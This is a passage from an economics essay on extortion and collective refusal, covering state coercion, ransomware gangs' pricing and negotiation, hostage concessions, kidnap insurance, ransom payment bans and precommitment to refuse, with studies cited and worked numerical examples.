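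The IMF (2026) lists demands such as higher mark-ups on goods, surcharges on loans, tariffs, quotas and political concessions, as well as transfers of money. A hegemon can demand more if it controls several things the other country benefits from. Suppose a country gains $30 million a year from imported machine parts and $50 million from foreign loans. A supplier that controls only the parts can't extract more than $30 million, but one that controls both can threaten a loss of $80 million. The loss could be larger if the country's factories need both to operate. The IMF cites China's Belt and Road Initiative, which offers developing countries loans as part of package deals, as an example of how a country can structure such relationships.

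Most of these threats, like the tariff threat in the fishing rights dispute, are closer to hard bargaining than to extortion, but the hegemon can still gain influence without cutting anyone off.

The target can protect itself by improving its disagreement point. Suppose the hegemon always extracts concessions worth half the loss it can threaten. The country in the example gives up $40 million of its $80 million gain and keeps $40 million. If it spends $15 million a year on alternative suppliers and lenders, and this reduces the threatened loss to $30 million, it gives up only $15 million to the hegemon and keeps $50 million. But if the alternatives cost $30 million a year, it keeps only $35 million, less than the $40 million it would keep without them.

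SUERF's *Geoeconomic pressure*, a summary of research by Clayton and his co-authors, warns that such protection can be counterproductive. A country that turns to suppliers at home also becomes a less useful trading partner for its neighbours. If governments all do this separately, they can together lose more in trade than they gain by avoiding concessions. Precautions against a threat can therefore make the world poorer even if nobody carries out the threat.

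A hegemon may also be able to pressure private companies instead of their government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, point out that companies give less weight than their government does to how giving in will affect the rest of the economy. For example, a manufacturer might agree to stop buying from the hegemon's rival because switching costs it only $1 million. If 50 others make the same choice, the rival's suppliers may leave the market, and the hegemon can then threaten the manufacturers' whole country with a much larger loss.

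## How ransomware groups set and collect ransoms

Ransomware gangs make thousands of similar demands, each with a price, so researchers can compare them far more easily than threats between states.

Meurs, Junger and colleagues divide an attack into stages in *Ransomware* (2022). The attackers get into an organisation's network and move through it to see what it holds. They may copy some files. Then they encrypt the originals, so that the victim can't open them, and leave a note explaining how to get in touch. The two sides negotiate, or the victim ignores the note. If the victim pays, the attackers should send a key that unlocks the files. If the victim doesn't pay, they may publish whatever they copied. Some gangs rent their software to other criminals for a share of the profits, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service.

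### Locked files and stolen data

Unlike Alice, whose button does no damage until she presses it, a gang that encrypts files does damage before it demands payment for the key. The victim can't work properly once its files are locked, and it loses that time whether or not it pays. Encryption is therefore a poor example of a transfer without destruction, even when the victim pays at once and the key works. It is still extortion, because the gang would have had no reason to lock the files if it had expected no payment.

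Because the files are already encrypted, the gang doesn't share Alice's problem of making her threat believable. If the victim refuses to pay, the files stay locked without the gang doing anything more.

A threat to publish stolen data is more like Alice's threat, because the worst of the harm never happens if the victim pays and the gang keeps its word. But while a victim who pays for a decryption key soon finds out whether it works, the gang can't prove that it has deleted every copy of the stolen data.

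The gang may not have the data. According to Meurs and colleagues, most groups that claim to have stolen data have not. In one published negotiation, the Akira gang first said it was listing the files it had taken, but soon admitted it hadn't taken any.

Most ransom money comes from attacks in which data is stolen. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied 430 organisations attacked between 2019 and 2022, using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Attacks with a confirmed theft accounted for 85% of all the money paid. Victims paid about €1.2 million on average when investigators had confirmed a theft and €89,000 when they hadn't. Some of this gap reflects other differences between the victims, such as their size. After allowing for these, the researchers found that theft made the payment 4.4 times larger but didn't make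 victims more likely to pay.

### One price for everyone

A gang that can't tell its victims apart has to charge them all the same. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, treat it as a monopolist selling people their own files. Each victim has a maximum price, which depends on how much the files are worth and how far the victim trusts the gang to return them. If the ransom is p, handling each payment costs c, running the operation costs F, and Q(p) victims are willing to pay, the gang's profit is

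(p − c) × Q(p) − F.

The most profitable ransom, p, satisfies (p − c)/p = −1/η(p), where c is the group's cost per paying victim and η(p), the price elasticity, is roughly the percentage change in the number of payers when the ransom rises by 1%.

A gang could look for the most profitable ransom by trial and error. Suppose 40 out of 100 victims pay a ransom of $300 and each payment costs $10 to handle. The gang makes $11,600 before fixed costs. If it raises the ransom to $350 and 35 victims still pay, it makes $11,900, so the increase is worthwhile. If only 30 pay, it makes $10,200 and should have kept the ransom at $300 or lowered it.

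A ransomware gang that charges every victim the same price can make the most money at a price most victims refuse, even though those victims lose their files. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues asked 149 people at a university open day in Kent how much they would pay to recover their files, and how much compensation they would want for losing them. Using the compensation answers, the researchers calculated that the most profitable ransom was about £950. Only about 10% of people would pay it, but the gang would make £99 per victim on average. At £150, more than 40% would pay, but the average would fall to about £60. The sample was small and young, and the questions were hypothetical, so the study illustrates how a high price can be more profitable but doesn't give reliable figures.

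Like Alice with her file-erasing button, a gang that knew the most each victim would pay could set ransoms that everyone would pay. The victims would all keep their files but would be hardly better off than if they had lost them.

In 2017, gangs were only beginning to research their victims' finances. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues describe one gang that spied on its victims' finances before choosing a ransom, which was slow. They suggested that criminals with many victims could use machine learning to sort the victims by willingness to pay. Gangs now also look up companies' revenue in commercial databases. *We wait because we know you*, a study of ransom negotiations by the security firm NCC Group, reports that attackers usually have a good idea of how much a victim will pay, if it pays at all, while the victim knows almost nothing about the attackers.

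### Whether a gang should haggle

Suppose the gang knows that the files are worth v to the victim, and the two sides take turns to make offers. Each loses something by waiting. If money or files received next week are worth a fraction δA of their present value to the gang and δB to the victim, theory predicts that the gang will open with a demand of

c + (v − c) × (1 − δB)/(1 − δA × δB)

and that the victim will pay it. If a week's delay costs each side 1%, the gang gets about half of what the files are worth, as in Nash's even split. But a company that can't send out invoices is in more of a hurry than a gang with other victims to attend to. If a week costs the victim 10% and the gang 1%, the gang gets 92%.

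It is less obvious why the gang should hold out for so much. Once the files are locked, even $50 is better for the gang than nothing, so the victim could offer $50 and wait. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, answer this with a model that the economist Reinhard Selten designed for kidnappings. The criminal demands D and the victim offers C. If the offer is too low, the criminal may lose his temper and destroy the files, with probability a × (1 − C/D). Otherwise he accepts the offer. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how volatile the victim thinks he is. If the files are worth W to the victim and the police never catch the criminal, his best demand is

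D = W × a/(1 + a).

If a is 0, the criminal gets nothing, because the victim knows the criminal will accept any offer. If a is 0.5 and the files are worth $10,000, the criminal demands $3,333. The victim could offer $3,000 instead, but with a 5% chance of losing the files, that would cost $3,350 on average, slightly more than paying in full. Even if a were almost 1, the demand would be only about $5,000. A criminal who could credibly refuse to read counter-offers could demand nearly the whole $10,000.

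A gang's second problem is that it may not know what its victims would pay. It might start high and offer a discount to anyone who refuses, but if victims learn of this, they will all wait for the discount. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues concluded that gangs should set a price and stick to it. When an employee of the security company F-Secure told four gangs that their price was too high, Cerber refused to lower its price, while the other three offered discounts of 17% to 67%. The researchers predicted that Cerber's approach would make more money and that other gangs would copy it.

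Gangs that attack large organisations have mostly negotiated ransoms with their victims. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, argue that haggling is profitable because companies are short of time and know little about the gang, so few can hold out for the lowest price. Negotiating also takes effort, so gangs negotiate only with victims who might pay a lot, and charge everyone else a small fixed ransom. This is consistent with a Dutch survey reported in The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Factors contributing negotiation payment and reporting ransomware victims*, in which none of the individual or freelance victims had negotiated, and only a few small businesses had.

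### What a key is worth to someone with backups

A victim with good backups doesn't need the gang's key to recover its data. In *On the Economics of Ransomware*, Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) express this as a rule that a victim should pay a ransom r only if r ≤ L/b, where L measures the loss from attackers permanently locking the data and b is the effort put into backups. Suppose a company would lose $70,000 if its last backup were a week old. With daily backups, it would lose at most a day's work, worth $10,000, and shouldn't pay more than that. The rule leaves out the cost of the interruption because the company bears that cost whether or not it pays the ransom.

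The following example combines this with the kidnapping model. Suppose Bob runs a company and a gang encrypts its files. The interruption costs him $200,000 whatever he does. Without a key or any backups, he would lose another $500,000. If he pays, the key has a 90% chance of working. The gang knows all this, and a is 0.5, so it demands a third of what the key is worth to him.

| Share of the $500,000 that backups save | Total loss if Bob refuses | Most that a key is worth | The gang's demand | Average total loss if Bob pays |
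|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $700,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 | $280,000 |
| 95% | $225,000 | $22,500 | $7,500 | $210,000 |

If the key were only 50% likely to work, each figure in the third and fourth columns would fall by almost half. An unreliable gang therefore has to charge less, even if the failures are accidental.

Suppose the gang has also copied Bob's customer records, and their publication would cost him $300,000. He thinks there is an 80% chance the gang will publish them if he refuses to pay and a 30% chance if he pays. Paying is worth another $150,000 to him, however good his backups are. With the best backups, the most he should pay rises from $22,500 to $172,500.

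A company's backups also protect others, because when many companies have them, gangs can't charge as much and have less reason to attack anyone. But each company considers only its own losses when it decides how much to spend. In a numerical example with 100 organisations, Laszka and colleagues find that if backups are cheap enough, the organisations buy so many that the attacker gives up. At somewhat higher prices, they would still be better off if they all bought enough to deter the attacker, but each buys too little and the attacks continue. At even higher prices, deterring the attacker is no longer worth the expense.

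The deterrent effect doesn't extend to stolen data, as Laszka and colleagues point out.

### What the negotiation records show

The Dutch records suggest that gangs charge according to what victims can afford. Organisations with more revenue paid larger ransoms, but not proportionally larger. *Ransomware Economics* states in its summary that each extra 1% of revenue raised the ransom by 0.12%, while its detailed results imply 0.39%. Even at the higher figure, a company with ten times the revenue would pay only about two and a half times as much.

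In one study, insured victims paid €708,000 on average and uninsured ones €133,000. After other differences were accounted for, insurance was associated with a ransom about 2.7 times larger, but not with a higher chance of paying. Gangs sometimes search a victim's files for its insurance policy, which could explain the larger ransoms. Organisations that depend heavily on their computers may also be more likely to buy insurance.

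Only 13 victims with fully working backups paid, but their average payment was €1.5 million, the highest of any group. They may have paid mainly to keep stolen data private. They may also have been unusually large organisations, since good backups had no clear effect on the amount paid once the researchers accounted for other factors.

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* adds 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 gangs. Victims who exchanged more messages got discounts more often, and larger ones:

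| Messages exchanged | Negotiations | Received a discount | Median discount | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | none | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 42% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 58% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 66% | 45% |

This doesn't prove that talking for longer lowers the price. A victim who has already decided to pay has more reason to keep writing, and a gang has more reason to bargain with someone who seems likely to pay. In the police and company records, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment. The two sides may exchange many messages in a short time when they are close to a deal and take many days when they are stuck.

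A discount means little if the first price was arbitrary. A gang that hopes for $300,000 can ask for $1 million and then give 70% off. Meurs and colleagues found that the size of the discount didn't predict whether victims paid, after controlling for the number of messages. Hiring specialists to respond to the attack made a discount more likely but had no clear effect on its size.

The paradox in the paper's title is that victims paid more often after a high demand followed by a discount than after a low fixed demand. This doesn't mean that high demands encourage payment, because gangs open negotiations with organisations they expect to have money, and the organisations that reply are more likely to need a decryption key. In the transcribed negotiations, higher first demands made payment less likely.

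The transcripts are also evidence against the advice never to haggle. The gang LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of only 8%, and 7% of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22% to 41%, and about a third of their victims paid. I would treat this as only suggestive, because the gangs differed in other ways and the transcripts come from a public archive rather than a random sample.

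### What victims get for their money

Official advice in Australia is never to pay a ransom. The Australian Institute of Criminology explains in *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026) that payment doesn't guarantee that victims will get their data back or that criminals won't sell or leak it.

Ransomware groups seem to withhold keys from paying victims fairly rarely. Meurs and colleagues examined the cases of 119 victims who paid, of whom three (2.5%) never received a key. Another eight (6.7%) received one that came late or at first worked badly or only in part. One company paid €300,000 after negotiating for two hours, then waited two days for a working key and lost nine days of business in all. These counts are probably too low, because victims don't always report what happened later.

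Nine of the 119 victims (7.6%) faced a further demand after paying. One paid €10,000, and the gang then claimed that this covered only one server and asked for about €1.3 million. The victim had no backups but refused, and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Another paid €6,000, was asked for €4,500 more, and got all its files back after paying that too. Nearly all of the nine lacked usable backups, so the gangs could still threaten them after the first payment.

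These cases give little support to the fear that paying makes a victim a target for another attack. Seventeen of the 481 organisations in the full dataset were attacked again, but the two hit again within days had not paid. They had restored their backups without properly cleaning their systems.

Much less is known about whether payment protects stolen data. None of the nine further demands involved data that a gang had failed to delete. That is only mildly reassuring, because a gang could sell a copy without contacting the victim again. Gangs also risk less damage to their reputation by secretly selling data than by supplying a decryption key that doesn't work, because the sale may never be discovered.

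### How much is lost for each euro paid

The ransom is usually a small part of what an attack costs. Victims also lose business while their systems are down and have to pay people to clean, replace and restore them.

*Ransomware Economics* reports that Dutch victims who went to the police between 2019 and 2022 estimated their losses at €433,191 on average. The 430 organisations in the paper's own sample paid €50.4 million in ransoms, an average of about €117,000, including those that paid nothing. Comparing the two averages suggests that victims lost roughly €3.70 for every euro the attackers received. If the victims counted the ransom among their losses, the attacks destroyed about €2.70 for each euro transferred.

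The two samples overlap but aren't identical, and victims made their estimates when they reported the crime, possibly before they knew the full cost. A few very large payments also greatly raise the average ransom. Half of those who paid handed over €35,000 or less.

Some estimates of the damage are much higher. The same paper cites an estimate that downtime in the United States cost $159.4 billion in 2021, about 200 times what a blockchain-tracking company thinks victims worldwide paid in ransoms that year. But that estimate covers only 576 organisations, and I find the implied average loss of $277 million each hard to believe.

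Even at the lower ratio, ransomware is very different from the case where Bob pays Alice $1,000 and nothing else changes. Ransoms still increase the gangs' share, but victims lose several times what the gangs gain. Stealing data without encrypting anything would bring ransomware closer to Alice's threat, because a victim who paid could keep working. Backups, which now give victims their best reason to refuse, would also no longer help them.

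## What happens when victims refuse to pay

Suppose a gang attacks 100 similar companies, spending $5,000 on each attack and demanding $50,000. A company that refuses loses data worth $80,000, so each company saves $30,000 by paying. If all 100 pay, they lose $5 million in total. But the gang covers its costs only if at least one victim in ten pays. If it knew that nobody would pay, it would have no reason to attack, and the companies would lose nothing.

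Bob can't bring this about alone, because his refusal lowers the share of victims who pay by only one percentage point. If some companies refuse, but too few, the companies as a group can end up worse off than if they had all paid. Suppose 80 refuse and 20 pay. The gang still covers its costs with $1 million instead of $5 million, so it carries on. The companies now lose $7.4 million, because the attacks do more damage even though less money goes to the gang.

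### A pledge never to concede

Governments face a similar problem when terrorists take hostages. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing the terrorists' demands. In the model, as described in *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003), the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how often attempts to take hostages fail. The terrorists then estimate their chance of taking hostages and the chance that the government will give in, and they attack if they expect to gain on average.

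Suppose a group values a concession at 100, a refusal at −20 and a failed attack at −40, and that half of all attacks fail. It will attack only if it thinks the government is more than 50% likely to give in. If the group believes the government's pledge not to give in, it will therefore not attack.

Now suppose the group wants publicity, so that holding hostages is worth 50 to it even if the government refuses. The government can then deter the group only by making more than 56% of raids fail, however firm its pledge is. If the group also welcomes martyrdom, so that it gains even from a failed raid, neither the pledge nor better security will deter it.

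Sandler and Arce list four conditions for a pledge not to concede to work. The terrorists must believe the pledge, concessions must be their only gain, both sides must have all the relevant information, and the government must spend enough on security to prevent successful raids. In the example, the spending matters only if another condition fails. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of the four holds in practice.

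The condition about information matters because a government doesn't know who the hostages will be when it makes the pledge. Suppose giving in would do the government 50 units of harm, while refusing would do 20 if the hostage is a junior official and 200 if the hostages are schoolchildren. It will keep its pledge if terrorists take the official but regret it if they take the schoolchildren, and they can choose whom to take. Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but it was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. The Reagan administration broke a similar pledge when it sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. Sandler and Arce think a government would need something like a constitutional amendment, or a heavy punishment for giving in, to rule out such exceptions.

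### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used records of political kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 to examine whether concessions encourage more kidnappings. Their statistical model estimated when the usual rate of kidnappings changed, and they compared three groups of countries: Britain and the United States, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for making concessions. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group. For the whole period, the range is 26% to 57%.

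A government that gets a hostage back by giving in can expect the terrorists to take roughly one more, which Sandler called "trading one for one" in Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*. If about a quarter of those later kidnappings also end in concessions, each concession eventually leads to about 1.3 more abductions.

Brian Michael Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking at RAND, an American research organisation, in the 1970s, is much more doubtful that refusing to pay deters kidnappers. His *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) cites a database that lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, therefore rank first and second, ahead of France and Germany,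 which reportedly pay.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped. Neither comparison accounts for how many people of each nationality were living or travelling in dangerous places. Americans might still top the list even if US policy had halved the number of Americans kidnapped.

The estimates from Brandt and colleagues also have weaknesses. Eight of the ten conceding countries are also in the European Union, so the two groups don't provide independent evidence. Even cases involving the conceding countries ended in concessions only 23.8% of the time in 2001–2013, compared with 10.7% for Americans. Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in formerly French North Africa, where they could reach Europeans more easily than Americans or Britons.

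Ransoms may also encourage kidnappers to take more people of every nationality. Jenkins quotes a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality but left this possibility open. If France's payments lead kidnappers to take Americans as well as French citizens, comparing the two countries will miss much of the effect. France, like Bob, would also bear only part of the harm caused by its own payments.

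Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Many want money from a family or an employer, and the United States doesn't stop private parties from paying. When Argentina's government refused to bargain with guerrillas in the 1970s, the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

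Refusal also clearly harms hostages. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, 33% from Britain and 25% from the United States. Some of this gap probably reflects hatred of the countries that fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. But kidnappers holding several people may also kill one to make the others' governments pay, for the same reason that Alice might ruin Bob in front of her other targets.

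Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations matters more than any policy on concessions. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, but few criminals there attempt kidnapping because the police are likely to catch them and the sentences are severe.

### Insurers who keep ransoms low

Companies that insure people against kidnapping pay ransoms but try to keep them small. Anja Shortland explains in *Governing kidnap for ransom* (2016) that unusually large profits for kidnappers set off booms in kidnapping, which would make the insurance unaffordable. Each insurer is still tempted to overpay, because a generous offer might bring its own client home sooner while other insurers face the higher demands that follow.

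The insurers solve this through Lloyd's of London, the market where they write or reinsure all kidnapping cover. In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, Shortland describes about 20 competing firms that follow the same negotiating rules. Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks them. Boing Boing's *How Lloyds of London solved the precarious market for kidnapping ransoms* (2016) quotes her as writing that most kidnappings can end for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

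This spares the insurers a choice between the hostage's life and an enormous ransom. It doesn't remove the motive for kidnapping, since $20,000 may still be a good return on a few weeks' work. It also depends on what other people pay. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out that if a government or an uninsured family pays a very high ransom, insurers will find it harder to hold down the next demand.

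Cyber insurers have been less disciplined than kidnap insurers. King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* reports Shortland's view that cyber insurers paid hackers' early demands without question because the sums were small and their clients wanted to get back to work. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* credits kidnap insurers with making clients harder to attack and giving kidnappers reasons to limit violence. Ransomware cover is newer, and insurers usually sell it as part of a broader policy.

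### The fall in ransomware payments

Ransomware victims have become less willing to pay, even though insurers have made no such agreement. The longest public record of how much they pay comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments to accounts it has linked to ransomware gangs. The figures below come from its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), except for the 2024 payment rate, which is from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the last row, which is a new calculation.

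| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments traced | $892 million | $820 million | −8% |
| Victims claimed by gangs | – | – | +50% |
| Share of victims who paid | about 64% | about 28% | −36 points |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 | +368% |
| Payments per claimed victim | – | – | −39% |

The fall in total payments may not be real, because Chainalysis keeps linking more accounts to gangs after a year ends. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to about $900 million. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million too. If the total reaches that figure, payments per claimed victim would be down by 33% instead of 39%.

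The number of claimed victims comes from eCrime.ch, which tracks the websites where gangs name organisations they say they have attacked. Chainalysis doesn't explain how it calculates the share who paid, so it is unclear how far the number of payments fell. The drop is about a third if the claimed victims are everyone the gangs attacked, but about two thirds if gangs name only victims who refuse to pay.

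The security firm Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, reports a much slower decline among its own clients. ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025) reports that 28% of Coveware's clients paid in early 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's clients may have better advice and backups than most victims. But if only 28% of them were already paying in early 2024, the sudden drop in Chainalysis's series may be partly due to how Chainalysis counts payments.

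Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), however, found that 48% of organisations whose data the attackers encrypted paid the ransom, close to the four-year average of about 50%. Sophos leaves out victims whose files the attackers copied but did not encrypt, and these victims rarely pay. Coveware's payment rate for this group fell from 19% in the third quarter of 2025 (cited in TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*) to 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

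The overall payment rate could therefore fall even if no type of victim became more willing to refuse. Suppose 50% of victims with encrypted files pay, and 15% of victims whose data was only stolen do. If attacks that only steal data rose from half of all cases to three quarters, the overall rate would drop from about 33% to 24%.

Victims of data theft have good reason not to pay, whatever other companies do. In February 2024, police took over the LockBit gang's systems and found data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026, another gang stole records belonging to many customers of a software company called Klue. Someone reportedly paid for their deletion, but Coveware says a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. If paying achieves so little, Bob can refuse without making a sacrifice for the other companies.

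The average payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176% in one quarter, to about $1.9 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Much of the increase came from a few law firms that paid to keep clients' records private. A gang can make a lot of money from a small number of such victims even if nearly everyone else refuses to pay.

### Why attacks didn't fall too

If refusal deters gangs, the number of attacks should eventually fall. It hasn't, perhaps partly because attacks have become cheaper. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access to others. According to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ, cited by Chainalysis, the average price of access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. At the later price, the median ransom would buy access to about 135 networks. Gangs have other costs, and good access to a large company still sells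 for much more. But if a gang can make money when one victim in 50 pays, refusal would stop it only if nearly every victim refused.

Gangs may also be attacking smaller organisations. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, thinks they expect small victims to pay faster. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap, high-volume attacks on medium-sized companies and expensive attacks on large ones. In the cheap attacks, gangs demand less but victims pay more often than average. But a move towards small victims is hard to reconcile with the large rise in Chainalysis's median payment, unless many of the smallest victims stopped paying. The median size of victims among Coveware's clients also grew by 50% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to 750 employees.

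Some of the extra attacks may not have happened. The security company Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. A refusal can also make an attack more visible. SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* reports a suggestion that more names appear because fewer victims pay, so gangs more often carry out their threats to publish.

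A fall in the share of victims who pay could greatly increase the number named. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations and name only those that refuse. If the share that pays falls from 64% to 28%, the number named doubles from 360 to 720 with no change in the number of attacks. A 50% rise in names would then mean that attacks had fallen by a quarter. But if the share falls from 28% to 23%, as in Coveware's figures, the number named rises by only 7%, and most of a 50% rise would have to come from more attacks or false claims. The larger estimate depends on the least certain figures in the record, and Chainalysis warns that gangs sometimes name victims who have paid.

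It may also be too soon to expect gangs to give up, especially since their total income has barely changed. Arete says some have reacted by contacting victims' employees and customers, or by searching the stolen files for material to make their threats more specific. Growth in the number of victims may be slowing. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 1,995 named victims in the first quarter, 5.3% more than a year earlier, after leaving out one gang whose mass attack had inflated the 2025 figure. The ten largest groups accounted for 71% of all named victims, so smaller gangs may be finding it harder to compete. Refusals to pay could be contributing to these changes by slowly making the business less attractive, but so could police action against the gangs.

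Refusing to pay can be very expensive. The casino company MGM didn't pay after an attack in 2023 and estimated that the attack cost it more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

### Banning payments

A government can try to solve the collective problem by banning ransom payments. In July 2025, the British government confirmed plans to stop public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, other businesses would have to tell the government before paying, and victims would have to report certain attacks. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (February 2026) still described these measures as proposals.

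In the United States, North Carolina and Florida had already passed laws, in 2021 and 2022 respectively, that forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransoms. Since May 2025, Australia has instead required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to report any ransom payment within 72 hours.

A ban on payments by public bodies could change many decisions. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data paid, the highest rate of any sector. But whether a ban deters attacks depends partly on whether gangs can tell who it covers. Suppose it covers 30 of the 100 companies in the opening example. If the gang knows which ones, it can attack only the other 70. If it doesn't, it will keep attacking all 100, because 70% is far above the 10% it needs. The 30 companies then lose $80,000 each instead of $50,000.

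Real gangs probably fall somewhere in between. Chainalysis describes them as opportunists who exploit whatever weaknesses they find. But they often look around a network before encrypting it, and could move on if they saw the owner wasn't allowed to pay. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* warns that private companies may become more attractive targets as a result. That would repeat what happened in Argentina.

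Bans may also lead victims to pay in secret. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for kidnapping for a time, with little apparent effect, and Jenkins thinks such laws may simply drive negotiations underground. A company that secretly pays a ransom can't ask the police for help, and the gang, which has proof of the illegal payment, can threaten to expose it. Requiring victims to report payments, without banning them, gives victims less reason to hide and could provide better evidence than the lists of names that gangs publish.

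The strongest objection to a payment ban is that some victims can't recover without a key. Mondaq's *UK Government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* notes that the ban's deterrent effect is untested, and that an attack on essential infrastructure could cause prolonged disruption if its operator can't pay. Baker McKenzie's *UK Government responds to ransomware proposals* warns that a ban may increase the risks it is meant to reduce. Money for backups and emergency help would make refusal less harmful, and gangs would then find it easier to believe that the government will enforce the ban. Without such help, a minister whose hospitals can't open their patients' records may make an exception, and gangs that expect this have a reason to attack hospitals.

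## The case for committing in advance to refuse

Once a gang has locked a hospital's records or taken a hostage, the target has strong reasons to pay, and the threatener knows it. A commitment to refuse has to come earlier. Bob makes it before any threat arrives, hoping that Alice will see there is no money to be had and leave him alone. The argument for doing this has four premises and a conclusion:

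1. A threat costs Alice something to make or to carry out.
2. She threatens only people she expects to pay.
3. Bob can bind himself not to pay.
4. Alice learns that he has done so before she binds herself to carrying out the threat.
5. Therefore she doesn't threaten Bob.

If all the premises are true, Bob keeps his full share and never has to refuse anything. But each of them can fail.

### Testing the premises

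Pressing the button costs Alice $500, but many threats cost almost nothing to make. Someone who emails a thousand strangers demanding money, and never intends to do anything if they refuse, has no reason to leave Bob off her list. Her email does him no harm as long as he ignores it. He has more to fear from someone who could also ruin him for free, because self-interest wouldn't stop her.

Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that potential targets could make threats less attractive by cooperating widely, so that anyone who threatens them gives up future trade, or by forming alliances to punish threateners. A restrained group can do both without breaking its own rules, as long as it punishes threateners in ways that aren't destructive, such as refusing to trade with them. The prospect of these losses can also lead those who still make threats to demand more.

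Threateners usually pick whoever looks easiest to extort, but committing to refuse isn't always enough to keep someone safe. As Armstrong points out in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Alice may ruin a known refuser as a warning to others. She can also threaten something that several people value. Suppose she threatens to mistreat animals that Bob and Carol both care about. If Bob has committed to refuse, she sends her demand to Carol instead, and if Carol then refuses, the animals suffer and Bob is as unhappy as Carol. People who value the same thing therefore have a reason to commit together.

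Bob also has trouble binding himself. If he is sure that Alice will press the button, paying her leaves him $9,000 better off than refusing, so the penalty for paying must be more than $9,000. A contract to pay a friend that much if he gives in would have the same weakness as Alice's bet with Dan, because Bob and the friend could agree to cancel it once the threat arrived. Bob needs a penalty that nobody can waive, such as one set by law.

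A public promise to refuse can work as a penalty if Bob would lose his reputation by breaking it. Baumann also suggests that potential targets accumulate things a threatener can't use, such as knowledge, rather than money. Refusing takes little willpower when the target has nothing suitable to hand over.

Finally, Alice has to learn of Bob's commitment before she makes her own. A secret commitment is worse than none, because she threatens Bob expecting him to give in, and he then refuses. She may also have committed herself before hearing of his commitment, so both have a reason to commit early. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that it can help to be the easier party to predict. If Alice can predict Bob perfectly but he can't predict her, he can be sure she knows about his commitment, but she can't prove hers to him.

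### How often refusal has to work

Bob can compare the two policies even if some threateners ignore his commitment. Let t be the chance that somebody threatens him if everyone knows he pays. Let r be the chance that he meets someone who threatens him and carries out the threat although he is known to refuse. If the demand is D and the harm is L, paying costs him t × D on average and refusing costs him r × L. Refusing is cheaper if

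r/t < D/L.

Suppose Bob faces demands for $1,000, each backed by a threat to cause him a $10,000 loss. Refusing costs him less on average than paying only if his chance of suffering the loss when known to refuse is less than a tenth of his chance of being threatened when known to pay. If he has a 40% chance of being threatened in a given year when known to pay, paying costs him an average of $400 a year. If he is known to refuse and has a 3% chance of meeting someone who inflicts the loss anyway, refusing costs him $300. If that chance is 6%, refusing costs $600 and he would do better to pay.

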